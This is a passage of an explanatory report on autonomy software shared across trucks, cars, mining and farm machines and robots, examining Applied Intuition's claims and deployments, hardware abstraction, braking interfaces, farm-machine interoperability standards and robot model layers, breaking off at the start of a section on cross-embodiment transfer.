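# Autonomy software shared across cars, trucks, farm machines and robots: hardware abstraction, simulation and responsibility for safety

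## What a shared autonomy stack is and who sells one

A shared autonomy stack is self-driving software that one firm supplies for several types of machine, such as cars, trucks, mining vehicles, tractors, military vehicles and robots. It includes the trained model that does the driving, the operating layer underneath it, and the tools engineers use to build and test both. Firms that sell these stacks claim that one product can work in both a highway truck and a quarry truck with limited adaptation, but most of the public evidence for this claim comes from the firms themselves.

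In this report, "shared" means that different kinds of machines use the same autonomy software, whether or not a person helps control them. Robotics researchers often use "shared autonomy" to mean that a person and a robot control one task together. For example, the person pushes a joystick while the software predicts which cup the person wants and steadies the robot's arm.

### Layers, roles and levels

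The stack has four main layers:

- The operating layer runs on the machine's own computers, where it schedules programs, passes messages between them, reads the sensors and sends commands to the actuators (the brakes, steering motors or joints that turn a command into movement).
- The autonomy model takes in sensor data and works out where the machine should go.
- The simulation and data tools store recordings from the machines, turn them into repeatable tests and help to train the next model.
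- The fleet software lets one control room monitor and command many machines.

The main example below is Applied Intuition, a Californian firm that advertises products in all four layers. Its "operating system" includes more than the touch screen in a car. In Latent Space's *Physical AI that Moves the World*, a podcast interview with the company's two founders, chief technology officer Peter Ludwig described the screen as one thin layer on top. The software beneath it controls motors, steering and brakes in real time, and delays that office software tolerates would make the vehicle unusable.

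The vendor of a shared autonomy stack writes the software, the machine maker builds the truck or combine and usually sells it under its own name, and the operator runs the machine in daily use. In a Japanese freight project that Applied Intuition (2026) described in March, Applied Intuition is the vendor and Isuzu Motors is the machine maker. Sometimes the operator deals with the vendor directly. Heidelberg Materials, which makes building materials and runs quarries, does this to automate trucks in its own fleet. Applied Intuition (2026) announced that project without naming a machine maker.

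How much of the driving the software does also varies. The engineering standards body SAE International grades road-vehicle automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to step in at any moment. *Isuzu, US Startup Team to Develop Self-Driving Trucks*, in IoT World Today, describes a Level 4 vehicle as "in full control of the driving under specific circumstances". The vehicle must also bring itself to a safe state if something fails, since it cannot count on a person to take over. Those circumstances, which the standards call the operational design domain, are the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which its developers designed it. A Level 4 truck may therefore be designed to drive itself only on one highway in dry weather.

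Sellers use the labels "L2+" and "L2++" for driver assistance that handles more situations, such as city streets. SAE defines neither label, and a human must still supervise. Applied Intuition uses one product name, Self-Driving System (SDS), for both supervised systems and those intended to be driverless. In Japan, its SDS for cars offers L2+ and L2++ assistance, and the company presents Levels 3 and 4 as later steps. Its SDS for trucks is intended to operate without a driver.

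### How Applied Intuition came to sell the whole stack

Qasar Younis, now chief executive, and Ludwig founded the company in 2017. The fullest account of its history is *Making a Billion Intelligent Machines* (Andreessen, Torenberg and Burger, 2026). It is not independent, because it was written for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in the company, and Marc Andreessen sits on the company's board. According to this account, most of the money in 2017 went to firms that planned to build a driving system, run the cars and take the whole market. Each firm wrote its own simulators and data systems, and engineers who changed employer started building the same tools again.

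Applied Intuition offered to sell those tools. Cruise and other large developers declined, so the company sold to smaller teams such as Voyage. It began with a simulator for planning, added one for perception, and then built infrastructure to manage data and run millions of simulations. Around 2018 or 2019, General Motors put out a tender for development tools, and Applied Intuition won it against 27 other bidders, including NVIDIA and Ansys. The company entered defence about eighteen months after its founding, then construction and mining, and then commercial trucks.

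In those years the company mostly helped other firms write their own driving software. Applied Intuition (2021) announced one such arrangement with Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary that was developing a Level 4 system for long-haul trucks. Applied Intuition now also sells its own truck driving system, so it competes with companies like its early customers.

Ludwig sorts Applied Intuition's more than thirty products into three groups. The first is simulation and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The second is operating systems, which the company began to write because its engineers disliked the ones on the market. The third is AI models, both those that drive the machines and the "world models" that predict how a scene will unfold. Applied Intuition launched its driving product, SDS, for passenger cars in 2025 and then extended it to trucking,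 mining and construction, according to the company's *Building Physical AI at National Scale in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

Customers can license part or all of the stack. TRATON, which owns Scania, MAN, International and Volkswagen Truck & Bus, chose an operating layer to which it can add autonomy later (TRATON and Applied Intuition, *The TRATON GROUP and Applied Intuition Announce TRATON ONE OS*, 2026). The mining equipment maker Komatsu's deal covers all three groups (Applied Intuition and Komatsu, 2025). Ludwig says a customer can also license the operating system and run another firm's autonomy on it.

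The founders compare this with Android, which Ludwig once worked on at Google. He says Google bought the phones then on sale, found about 50 operating systems on them, and could not make its apps run equally well on all of them. So it offered phone makers one good operating system. He says vehicles and heavy machines are now in the same position as phones were then.

The comparison with Android fits the operating layer well, although Younis himself points out that Android is not safety-critical. It fits the autonomy model less well. A phone's weight makes no difference to its map application, but software that drives a loaded truck has to allow for a stopping distance, a turning circle and a blind area that no car has.

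### What is in service and what is only announced

Applied Intuition tells customers and the press that 18 of the top 20 global automakers use its products. The podcast's hosts and Andreessen and colleagues give the same figure, but only for non-Chinese automakers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its summary *Applied Intuition OEM autonomy platform* that these carmakers buy testing and validation software. The figure therefore mainly measures how widely the company's tools are used, and is weak evidence of how many cars drive with its autonomy model.

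The deals below are more informative, because each involves a named partner and a definite product.

| Machines | Partner | What Applied Intuition supplies | Published stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks, Japan | Isuzu | Autonomy model and the data and simulation tools behind it | On public roads since 2025 with a safety driver; daily runs with cargo on a 450 km route planned from spring 2026 | Applied Intuition |
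| Mining vehicles | Komatsu | Operating system, autonomy for haulage and collision avoidance, tools | Deal in September 2025; in use in mining by August 2026, with no site or number of machines given | Applied Intuition and Komatsu; Applied Intuition |
| Quarry trucks, Australia | Heidelberg Materials | Autonomy for haulage | Announced in April 2026 for one quarry, with more to follow if it succeeds | Applied Intuition |
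| Trucks, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed AI company | Autonomy model and operating system | Announced in August 2026; thousands of trucks planned by 2030 | Applied Intuition |
| New trucks of four brands | TRATON | Operating system, developed jointly | Hardware tests from April 2026; rollout targeted for 2028 | TRATON and Applied Intuition |

The Isuzu trucks have the best-documented record in the table, but the accounts conflict. Younis said in the podcast that the company runs driverless trucks in Japan "right now", and Andreessen and colleagues also write that trucks were operating there without drivers. According to the company's own announcement of March 2026, however, the trucks that have run since 2025 have a safety driver, driverless operation is a goal, and Isuzu will launch a Level 4 truck in the fiscal year ending on March 31, 2028. News On Japan's *Isuzu Begins Full Development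 of Second-Generation AI Truck* reported the same target in September 2026, using the usual Japanese name for that year, "fiscal 2027". The announcement is the more specific account, and Isuzu's chief executive put his name to it. Most likely, these trucks are prototypes of a Level 4 system that carry real freight, and the launch without a driver is still to come.

The Saudi plan is much larger and at a much earlier stage. Bloomberg News' *Saudi AI firm Humain, Applied Intuition partner on self-driving trucks* (2026) also gives 2030 as the deployment date. Applied Intuition says some trucks are already in the country, but the partners have agreed only to explore uses in robotaxis, ports and mines.

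Military work is harder to assess from outside. Applied Intuition's *2025 In Review* reports that one project built and fielded autonomy for a military vehicle in ten days. If so, fitting the software to a new machine can be quick, but the build time doesn't show how well the vehicle drove or under what conditions.

The gap between advertising and named deployments is widest for combines and humanoid robots. Applied Intuition's *Intelligent Agriculture* offers an autonomy stack for tractors, harvesters and sprayers without naming a customer, a machine or a site. Two other sources suggest that the company does have business in farming. Its job advertisement *Solution Engineer* mentions agriculture projects for major machine makers, and Andreessen and colleagues list farming among the fields in which it has production work. But none of the three sources identifies a combine that drives using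 the company's software. When Ludwig discussed combines in the podcast, he was describing the older technique of guiding them along a fixed path by satellite positioning accurate to one or two centimetres.

Applied Intuition appears to be at an even earlier stage with humanoids. Its website lists them among the machines that need its operating system, but the industries listed in its *News & Insights* run from automotive to agriculture and don't include robotics. The company has advertised for a humanoid software lead to build "functional demonstrations on multiple robot hardware platforms" that will inform the product roadmap, which suggests it is still deciding what to sell. Ludwig, speaking about the industry and not his own firm, called humanoids "pretty brittle" and gave overheating actuators as an example.

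### Other sellers, and firms that keep the stack to themselves

NVIDIA supplies computing hardware for several types of machine. Its DRIVE hardware runs Applied Intuition's L2+ software for cars, and both firms promote the combination in Applied Intuition's *Advancing Autonomy*. John Deere's self-driving tractors also use NVIDIA processors, according to NVIDIA's *How AI and Robotics are Driving Agricultural Productivity and Sustainability*. NVIDIA also develops its own driving software and robot models, so it is both a partner and a competitor of firms like Applied Intuition.

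TIER IV, a Japanese company, builds its products on Autoware, open-source driving software that anyone may use and change. In November 2026 TIER IV set out a roadmap with the Autoware Foundation for a second version (Walford 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, November). Apex.AI sells only an operating layer. According to Robotics 24/7, the farm machinery group AGCO used it in 2022 on a self-driving farm vehicle, the Fendt Xaver, and Daimler Truck invested in Apex.AI.

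Buyers use more than one of these sellers. Isuzu works with Applied Intuition on heavy trucks, but it chose TIER IV's software and NVIDIA's computers for its Level 4 buses (Leggett, 2026, *Isuzu deploys Level 4 autonomous buses*). It also has a partnership with Gatik, a specialist in short-haul deliveries, for a business that should start in 2027, according to Automotive Fleet. HUMAIN, too, has picked a different platform for its robotaxis, NVIDIA's DRIVE Hyperion, according to Telecompaper's *Humain, Nvidia bring robotaxi-ready platform to Middle East*. There may be ordinary commercial reasons for these choices, such as a local partner or a wish not to depend on one supplier. Still, Isuzu did not find one vendor's stack so much better or cheaper that it used it for both trucks and buses.

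Other firms keep most of the work in-house. Tesla writes driving software for the cars it builds. Waymo writes its own and also runs its robotaxi service, though Sacra notes that it has begun to put its system into partners' vehicles. The farm machine maker John Deere has its own autonomy platform and an internally developed simulator, which its engineers present in the NAFEMS webinar *Autonomy in Action*. Its competitor Kubota instead uses a platform from a specialist, Agtonomy, and is fitting it first to a diesel tractor for vineyards and orchards, Power Progress reported.

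An integrated firm can choose one set of sensors and one computer and tune everything to them. It also has access to every recording from its machines without negotiating for the data. A vendor gives up much of that control to reach a larger market.

### Does sharing pay?

Andreessen and colleagues report that one of Applied Intuition's founding beliefs was that no single maker of autonomous vehicles would gain more than a single-digit share of the world car market. The business case for sharing is that the manufacturers of all the other cars would also need the technology, but few could afford to build an autonomy organisation of a thousand people.

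Applied Intuition's case for going beyond cars, made in *Inside Physical AI Day* (2026), is that data from one environment improves models in another, test scenarios carry over, and several industries can share the cost of the infrastructure. The company gives no measurements to support these claims. Its revenue does show that customers in several industries will pay. *Applied Intuition wants to turn robotics into child’s play* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that cars bring in only about a third of it, and *Applied Intuition at $830M/year up 2x YoY* (Asplund, 2026) estimates annual recurring revenue of $830 million in 2025, double the 2024 figure. But revenue from tools and operating systems is not evidence that the driving model transfers.

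A simple sum shows what the argument depends on. Let F be the cost of building and maintaining the shared layers, aᵢ the cost of adapting and testing them for machine type i, and sᵢ the cost of a separate system for that machine. Sharing is cheaper when

F + Σaᵢ < Σsᵢ

In an invented example, separate systems for five machine types cost 100 each, or 500 in all. A shared core that costs 150, plus 20 to adapt it to each type, brings the total to 250, half as much. If each adaptation costs 80, the total is 550, more than the separate systems.

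Public evidence is mixed on how much work it takes to adapt a shared stack to a new machine or industry. Applied Intuition claims on its website that its operating system cuts integration effort "by up to five times", but gives no baseline. It also says that its architecture stays the same while the platform adapts to each machine. Yet Andreessen and colleagues, who have reason to stress reuse, write that the company entered each new industry by hiring specialists and "rebuilding the product around the constraints" of the customer, the procurement system and the safety cases. Both accounts can be true if the architecture carries over but much of the product built on it does not.

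The core is also a recurring expense. Ludwig says the company's technology has changed completely about every two years. That strengthens the case for spreading the cost, since few machine makers would want to pay for such rewrites alone. It also means that the buyer of a machine that lasts twenty years depends on a vendor that may have replaced its technology several times before the machine wears out. TRATON's contract shows one way to limit this dependence. The two firms describe the platform as modular and "white-box", meaning that TRATON can see inside it, and it combines TRATON's own code with open-source parts.

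A fault in a shared stack can also affect every kind of machine that runs it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables many machines or safeguards at once. In 2026 Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways after some of them had entered construction zones, according to Walford (2026), in the June *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Waymo controlled that whole fleet. If a similar fault lay in software common to cars, freight trucks and quarry trucks, the vendor would first have to work out which machines it affected, and several machine makers and operators would then have to decide whether to stop theirs. But a vendor that finds a fault on one machine can repair it on all of them, if the repair suits them all.

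Both the saving and the risk depend on how much of the software is the same on every machine. A tractor and a truck may use an identical scheduler but completely different braking models.

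## Running the same software on different chips, sensors and actuators

A hardware abstraction layer is software that lets programs use different sensors, chips and actuators through one fixed interface. For example, a driving program can request a deceleration of 3 m/s², and code written for the particular truck or car turns that request into engine and brake commands. To move the program to another machine, a vendor should need to change only the code below the interface.

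One braking decision shows where these interfaces lie. Suppose a truck is approaching a stationary car:

1. A camera records the scene, and a device driver (the program that operates one piece of hardware) puts the image in memory with a time stamp.
2. The operating system delivers the image to the program that needs it.
3. A neural network running on the truck's chip processes the image, and the autonomy software puts out a desired deceleration.
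4. A controller specific to the truck turns this figure into requests to the engine and brakes, and the brake controller sets the pressure that slows the wheels.

Each step has some parts that are standard and some that engineers rewrite for each machine.

### Cameras and calibration

Image formats and time stamps can be the same on every machine, but the device driver and calibration change with the camera. The calibration is a set of numbers that describes the lens and the camera's exact position and angle. Engineers usually have to calibrate each vehicle because no two cameras sit at quite the same angle.

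Small errors in the camera height or mounting angle that the software assumes can cause large errors in its distance estimates. On a flat road, a point 50 m ahead appears 1.6° below the horizon from a car's camera 1.4 m above the road, and 2.9° below from a truck's camera at 2.5 m. If the truck's software still used the car's camera height, it would place the point only 28 m away, and the truck might brake hard for no reason. On the car, an error of half a degree in the mounting angle can make the software estimate 73 m instead of 50 m, so that the car brakes late.

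An end-to-end model uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a path or commands, so it may never calculate this distance explicitly. But it may still perform worse when the camera's height or angle differs from those in its training images.

An interface also can't supply measurements that the machine has no sensor for. Ludwig told Latent Space that Applied Intuition puts lidar, which measures distance with laser light, on its development vehicles. The lidar gives the distance to each pixel of the camera image, and the model learns to estimate depth from the camera alone. The company can then leave lidar off the production vehicle to save money. Military vehicles need different sensors. They often work at night and should not reveal themselves by emitting energy, so Ludwig's team prefers infrared cameras to lidar or radar. A program written for "the front sensor" would receive very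 different information on these machines.

### Operating systems and messages

Once the image is in memory, the operating layer must get it to the neural network in time. Many developers build this layer with AUTOSAR, a standard from a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, or ROS 2, an open-source project for robots.

AUTOSAR has two main versions. The Classic Platform is for small controllers that run a fixed schedule, such as brake controllers. The Adaptive Platform is for larger computers whose programs can change during the vehicle's life. AUTOSAR's *Adaptive Platform Release Overview* (2025) and *Classic Platform Release Overview* (2025) both describe release R25-11, dated November 27, 2025. AUTOSAR scheduled the presentation of the next release for December 3, 2026, according to its *Release Event R26-11*.

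Despite its full name, Robot Operating System, ROS 2 is a set of libraries and tools that runs on top of an operating system such as Linux. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* announced the current long-term version in May 2026, with support until May 2031. AUTOSAR's Classic Platform is moving a little closer to ROS 2. AUTOSAR reported after its 2025 release event that Release R25-11 added Classic Platform support for DDS, a messaging standard that ROS 2 also builds on.

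These standards specify how programs describe and exchange messages. Engineers still have to decide for each machine which program runs on which processor, how much memory it gets and which programs take priority. The standard can also differ between customers. According to Siemens, which sells AUTOSAR tools, most carmakers choose one AUTOSAR release for a generation of vehicle electronics, often adding features of their own or from other releases. A vendor with five customers may therefore have to support five variants of AUTOSAR.

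Processor support is uneven too. ROS 2's *Lyrical Luth Supported Platforms* puts 64-bit Intel-type and Arm processors in its highest support tier on Ubuntu 26.04, a version of Linux, but 32-bit Arm processors in the third. The same program may compile for all of them, but a developer who picks a 32-bit Arm chip gets much less help from the project.

The typical failure at this layer is a correct message that arrives late. If a camera takes 30 images a second and a queue holds three old ones, the network processes an image that is 100 ms old. A truck travelling at 80 km/h moves 2.2 m in that time. Each program can pass its own tests while the whole chain is too slow, so engineers have to measure the delay from the camera to the brakes on the actual machine.

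### Fitting the network to the chip

A trained network consists of many weights and a description of the calculations that use them. A compiler turns this description into instructions for one type of chip. To make the network fit and run fast, engineers often store the weights with fewer digits, merge several calculations into one and replace operations that the chip doesn't support. Standard file formats can carry the network from one compiler to another, but each chip needs its own build and tests. Rounding differs between chips, so the same image can produce slightly different outputs. Most of these differences are harmless, but a difference near a threshold could change whether the vehicle brakes.

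This work is harder for a company like Applied Intuition than for a firm that runs AI in a data centre. Ludwig said a developer of language models can assume an NVIDIA chip and write for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. Safety-critical machines use chips from many companies, with several processor architectures. He said his company's operating system now supports all the ones it needs, and that its engineers write much of the low-level code in C++ and occasionally use assembly language, which is specific to one processor family.

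The deadlines are also stricter than on a phone. A phone's screen stutters if an image takes too long to draw, but if a truck's perception software takes too long, its output describes a road that the truck has already passed. Engineers have to limit the longest delay as well as the average, because a single slow result can come just when the truck needs to brake. A phone can close other apps or slow itself down when it gets hot, but a truck can't pause its perception software at 80 km/h. It can't count on a data centre either. Younis said that most of the company's software has to run on the machine itself because network coverage is patchy.

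Memory is another limit. Ludwig said that a language model with two billion weights could run on an embedded computer, the kind built into a machine. Those weights take up 4 GB at 16 bits each, or 2 GB at 8 bits. If the chip reads every weight once per image and handles 20 images a second, the 8-bit version moves 40 GB a second, not counting intermediate results. The camera software, maps and operating system share the same memory.

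For this reason, Applied Intuition derives smaller models from the large ones it runs in data centres. Ludwig compared the process to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. How small the model has to be depends on the vehicle. Applied Intuition's *Why Autonomy at Scale Requires a Platform with Hardware Flexibility* (2026) points out that some electric cars lack liquid cooling and that many sports cars have no room for a large computer. Makers also often choose the chip years before production starts. Two vehicles with nominally the same driving software could therefore run networks of different sizes, and tests of the larger network would not show how well the smaller one drives.

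Radiation can also flip a bit in a processor. Ludwig gave this as one reason the operating system needs fallbacks, which may include a backup computer.

### From a desired deceleration to brake pressure

The best public account of the last step comes from older research on trucks that follow each other automatically. *Truck CACC System Design and DSRC Messages* (Lu and Shladover, 2018) describes a system that PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, built for three Volvo trucks. The upper level of the software compares the truck's speed and distance with the desired values and calculates the acceleration or deceleration needed. The lower level turns that into commands for the engine, the engine retarder (which uses the engine to slow the truck) and the service brakes (the ordinary friction brakes). The control software updates its output every 20 ms.

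PATH had used this division for more than twenty years on cars, SUVs, buses and heavy trucks. This is good evidence that an interface based on acceleration can work across road vehicles, though the software above it was a set of equations rather than a trained model.

The lower level depended heavily on the machine. PATH's earlier Freightliner truck had an automatic transmission with a torque converter (a fluid coupling between engine and gearbox) and its own retarder. The Volvos had neither, so engineers needed a different model of the drivetrain. The upper level also contained some details specific to the truck. Its formula for closing in on a slower vehicle included two minimum speeds that the researchers found by experiment on this Volvo model, and they noted that other trucks might need different values.

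The commands travelled over J1939, SAE International's family of standards for networks in heavy vehicles, including construction and farm machines. SAE International's *J1939 Digital Annex* (2026), revised on June 29, 2026, is a searchable catalogue of the message and data definitions that used to be in a separate document, J1939/71, according to that document's February 2025 edition (SAE International, 2025). SAE International's *CAN FD Data Link Layer* (2022) specifies a newer version of J1939 for faster networks and provides for functional safety and cybersecurity. ISO (2023) defines J1939-based messages between a truck and its trailer for brake demand, cylinder pressure and the state of the anti-lock brakes, but contains no plan for testing whether different makers' products work together.

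On most trucks, the autonomy software sends a request to a brake controller designed around a human driver, rather than setting the brake pressure itself. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) describes such a controller in a case study at Scania. It runs the friction brakes and also interprets the driver's pedal input. The study covers the service brakes partly because Scania was likely to reuse the whole subsystem in an automated truck. It also lists several other ways the truck can brake, each with different performance. A request to brake can therefore lead to any of several physical actions on one truck, and the maker's software chooses among them.

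A second project with Volvo trucks shows how this can fail. According to *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2023), a summary by California's transport department (Caltrans), PATH adapted its system for four new trucks. Volvo didn't accept the first project's control method and preferred another for safety reasons. With that method, any use of the service brake switched off engine torque control, so the automatic system couldn't speed the truck up again until the driver turned torque control back on. Volvo's own adaptive cruise control worked the same way.

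To change this, Volvo would have had to work with Bendix, which supplied the brake controller, on new hardware or software. The research team could not arrange this. The team worked on possible solutions for a year and shipped a truck to Volvo in North Carolina. The US Federal Highway Administration then stopped the project, mainly because of the delay. Caltrans concluded that retrofitting control functions had become much harder than five or ten years earlier because modern vehicles depend so heavily on proprietary software.

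A vendor with a contract from the machine maker is in a better position than PATH was, because the maker has a commercial reason to help. But the brake controller may still belong to a third firm. PATH's case may also explain why vendors announce partnerships with machine makers instead of selling kits that fit any truck.

### The same command, two stopping distances

Even a brake interface that works perfectly doesn't make vehicles brake alike. On a level road, the distance a vehicle needs to stop is roughly

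d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration after that. The table compares a car and a loaded truck at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s. The delays and decelerations are assumed values for illustration.

| Vehicle | Assumed delay t | Assumed deceleration a | Distance during delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 7 m | 31 m | 38 m |
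| Loaded truck | 0.8 s | 4.5 m/s² | 18 m | 55 m | 73 m |

If the vendor moved its software from the car to the truck without changing these values, the software would command a full stop 38 m from an obstacle. Under the assumptions in the table, the truck would reach the obstacle at 64 km/h.

Published values suggest that the car's figures are conservative. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), a simulation study of cars that also receive warnings by radio, uses an emergency braking rate of 9 m/s² and a 120 ms delay between the decision to brake and the brake force. A car with those values would stop in about 30 m. But the study counts detection time separately, while the 0.3 s in the table could include some of it.

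The 4.5 m/s² assumed for the truck is higher than the braking rates commanded in one set of experiments. A presentation published by UGPTI (2021), a transport institute in North Dakota, lists automatic braking commands of 1.0 to 3.5 m/s² for a convoy whose loaded trucks weighed 21 to 22 tonnes. Those trucks may have been able to brake much harder in an emergency. At 3.5 m/s² and the same delay, the truck in the example would need 88 m to stop.

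The formula also leaves out the time the brakes take to reach full force. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) includes jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, in its calculation of stopping distance. A steady build-up lasting T seconds adds about v·T/2 to the distance. This matters most on trucks, because their brakes use compressed air, which takes time to fill the brake chambers. A build-up of 0.4 s, again an assumed value, would add more than 4 m at 80 km/h.

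### What the interface has to state

For the autonomy software to allow for these differences, the interface must describe the machine as well as accept commands. At a minimum it should cover:

- **Units.** A request for "30" could mean 30 per cent of full braking or 3.0 m/s² in steps of 0.1. The interface also has to state which sign means braking, and whether the figure includes the effect of a slope.
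- **Delay.** The software needs the time until the brakes begin to act and the time until they reach full force. Both can change with temperature or wear, so a range is more useful than a single number.
- **Limits.** The available deceleration depends on the load, the tyres and the road. There may also be a limit on what a given sender may request. In the two simulation studies, a radio warning can trigger at most 4 m/s². Stronger braking has to come from the car's own sensors and meet an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade that determines how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function.
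- **Update rate.** The brake controller has to know how often to expect a new command and how long the last one stays valid. For the radio link between their trucks, Lu and Shladover put a number in each message that increased by one every 100 ms, so that a missing message left a gap in the count.
- **Behaviour on failure.** If commands stop arriving, the controller might hold the last one, release the brakes or stop the truck. The vendor and the machine maker have to agree on which.

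A truck transmission provides a small example of the last item. In J1939, another system can request braking through an external brake request message, and the brake system reports whether this function is available. If that report is missing or invalid for five seconds, the transmission controller records a fault and switches off hill start aid, the function that keeps the truck from rolling back, according to ServiceRanger's *Fault Code 24*, a page for repair workshops. Five seconds is reasonable for a truck about to pull away on a slope, but far too long for a driverless truck at 80 km/h, which would travel 111 m in that time.

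The Volvo project suggests that the description should also include how a command affects other functions. The brakes slowed the truck as requested, but they also disabled the engine control that the software needed next. SAE International's *Heavy Vehicle Controls Prioritization and Conflict Resolution* (2020) covers the related problem of competing requests to speed up and slow down.

### When one firm's device controls another firm's machine

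Farm machinery has gone further than road vehicles in letting products from different makers control each other. One company's tractor can pull another company's baler and communicate with it over ISOBUS, the trade name for the standard ISO 11783. A function called tractor-implement management (TIM) also lets the baler command the tractor. According to Future Farming, the functions it can control include the tractor's hydraulic valves, the clutch of the shaft that powers the implement, the rear linkage, starting and stopping, forward or reverse direction, and ground speed. A baler could stop the tractor when a bale is ready and drop the bale without the farmer touching anything.

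The industry group AEF launched Tractor Implement Management (TIM) in 2019, according to *Aef's New Tractor Implement Management Landing Page Is Informative, User-friendly*. Precision Farming Dealer reported that an earlier attempt, ISOBUS Class 3, lacked the secure communication that makers needed to let other brands' implements control their tractors.

AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* sets out how the permission works:

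1. The maker tests its tractor or implement in an AEF laboratory against the ISOBUS standard and the AEF's own guidelines.
2. A second certification covers the product with its final software. The product then carries a digital certificate.
3. When a farmer first connects a tractor and an implement, each checks the other's certificate, and they exchange a shared key.
4. They check the key each time the combination starts. The implement can command the tractor only if the check succeeds.

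The certificate shows that a product is authentic and passed the compatibility tests, but not that every command will be sensible on a wet slope. The AEF states that "the manufacturers alone are responsible" for the safety of their products. Because the second certification covers a final software version, a maker that frequently updates its software has to consider whether the certificate still applies.

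Getting this far took testing as well as written standards. Peter van der Vlugt, the AEF's chairman, acknowledges that firms interpret complex standards such as ISO 11783 differently, so a tractor and an implement may not work together (van der Vlugt, in *The AEF*). Since 2001, engineers from competing firms have therefore met at "Plugfests" to connect their products. At one event they could run up to 48 tests in 45-minute slots, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *AEF SPRING PLUGFEST BRINGS AG INDUSTRY TOGETHER FOR INTEROPERABILITY TESTING*. The rules also keep changing. AEF's *What's new?* announces a second generation of TIM and a fourth release of its underlying guideline.

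Mining has a much narrower interface. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2021) defines J1939 messages that let another firm's collision-avoidance device slow a machine, stop it or keep it from moving. The device can't steer the machine or speed it up. The specification covers forward and backward movement along a path and includes a switch to override the device. It is "not intended for plug-and-play", and leaves some details for the makers of the machine and the device to negotiate. The machine's human operator remains responsible for operating it safely.

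A farmer can therefore connect two certified products even if their makers never worked together, while a mine needs the makers to agree first. Full autonomy software needs more control than either interface gives an outside device, so a vendor of a shared stack will usually have to negotiate with each machine maker, even where a standard covers the messages.

### A robot example with three layers

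Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RynnBrain 1.1*, describe a similar design for robots. Their team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy used one kind of model on the Unitree G1 humanoid, the two-armed Astribot S1 and the Tianji-Wuji, which has two arms and many-jointed hands. The software has three layers:

- The model layer takes in camera images, an instruction and the robot's current position, and predicts the next 32 steps of movement.
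- The control layer runs two loops. One runs 30 times a second, coordinates the timing of the model and can switch to another source of commands. The other runs 200 times a second, fills in the movements between the predicted steps and sends the robot a command every 5 ms.
- The embodiment layer translates these commands for the motors of the particular robot, and reports the robot's position back in a standard form.

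The software uses two loops because the motors need commands faster than the model can produce them. The model starts calculating a new plan every five steps, while the robot is still carrying out the old one. To avoid a jolt, the software keeps the new plan close to the old one for the steps the robot will complete during the calculation, a number it estimates from the last ten calculation times. On a slower chip, the robot would follow its old plan for longer and react later to anything new, even with the same model.

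All three robots share a format of 81 numbers, with fixed places for arms, grippers, hands, torso and head. A mask switches off the places for parts that a robot doesn't have. The Tianji-Wuji uses 54 of the numbers and the Astribot uses 23. Training can therefore mix recordings from different robots, and what the model learns about moving an arm on one can help it on another.

Li and colleagues write that engineers can add a robot by writing only a new embodiment layer. That is true of the software around the model, but the team also had to fine-tune the model itself on recordings of people operating all three robots by remote control. The G1 humanoid only partly fit the common format. The model used 14 of the format's numbers for the robot's hands and predicted another 64 outside the format. A separate whole-body controller then turned all 78 into joint positions. The controlled comparisons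 with other models covered only the Astribot and the Tianji-Wuji.

The embodiment layer also has to label each camera image with the name used in training. If an engineer swapped the left and right cameras, every message would still have the correct format, but the robot would reach to the wrong place.

### How "hardware-agnostic" is the software?

Applied Intuition calls its Self-Driving System "hardware-agnostic", but the company's own statements describe something narrower than the term's literal meaning, which is that a customer could choose any sufficiently powerful chip and any good sensors.

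Ludwig said that Applied Intuition fully supports "a preferred set" of sensors, from which customers can choose, and will add others if a customer feels strongly. A partnership announced by Applied Intuition and LG Innotek (2026) goes further by optimising the driving system for LG Innotek's cameras, lidar and radar. LG Innotek is also supplying digital versions of its sensors for Applied Intuition's simulator. A carmaker that picks another brand could presumably still use the software, but it would start without the optimisation and digital versions developed under this partnership.

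Applied Intuition says its driver-assistance software is optimised for NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin and the newer Thor. In its article on hardware flexibility, the company criticises competitors whose software is "hyper-optimized for a specific chip", but also says that sensors, computers and software "must be designed and validated together".

These statements are compatible because the upper layers can stay the same while engineers tune the lower ones for each chip, much as PATH kept its upper level and replaced the drivetrain model. The software is portable in that sense, but "hardware-agnostic" suggests that the choice of hardware hardly matters. The company's own account of heat, space, deadlines and joint tuning shows that it matters a great deal. It would be more accurate to say that the software works on a list of supported hardware, which the company can extend.

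Ludwig said his engineers can tune delays and memory use throughout the system because they write all of its software. A customer who licenses only the operating system can choose another firm's autonomy software, but gives up part of that performance advantage.

The announcements leave out how long it takes to move the driving system to a new chip and how the move affects its worst-case delay and its driving. TRATON's trucks may provide a better test. TRATON and Applied Intuition say their shared platform will let TRATON replace or combine computers without rewriting the platform or its applications. The first trucks with it are due in 2028, so TRATON is probably some years from replacing a computer in a production model.

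## Moving a trained model from one machine to another

A hardware abstraction layer can supply a model with the right camera images and carry out its commands, but it can't change what the model has learned about its original machine. Cross-embodiment transfer means using a model trained on one vehicle or robot to control a different one. Researchers have measured how well this works for cars, mostly in simulation, and for small robots and robot arms, partly on real hardware. There seem to be no published measurements of transfer from a road vehicle to a combine or a humanoid.

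### Why a driving model absorbs its vehicle

An end-to-end driving model often learns by imitation. Developers record camera and lidar data together with the path an expert driver took, and training adjusts the network until its path comes close to the expert's. If all the recordings come from one car, the car's width, weight and turning circle never vary in the data, so the network learns to drive as if they were fixed.

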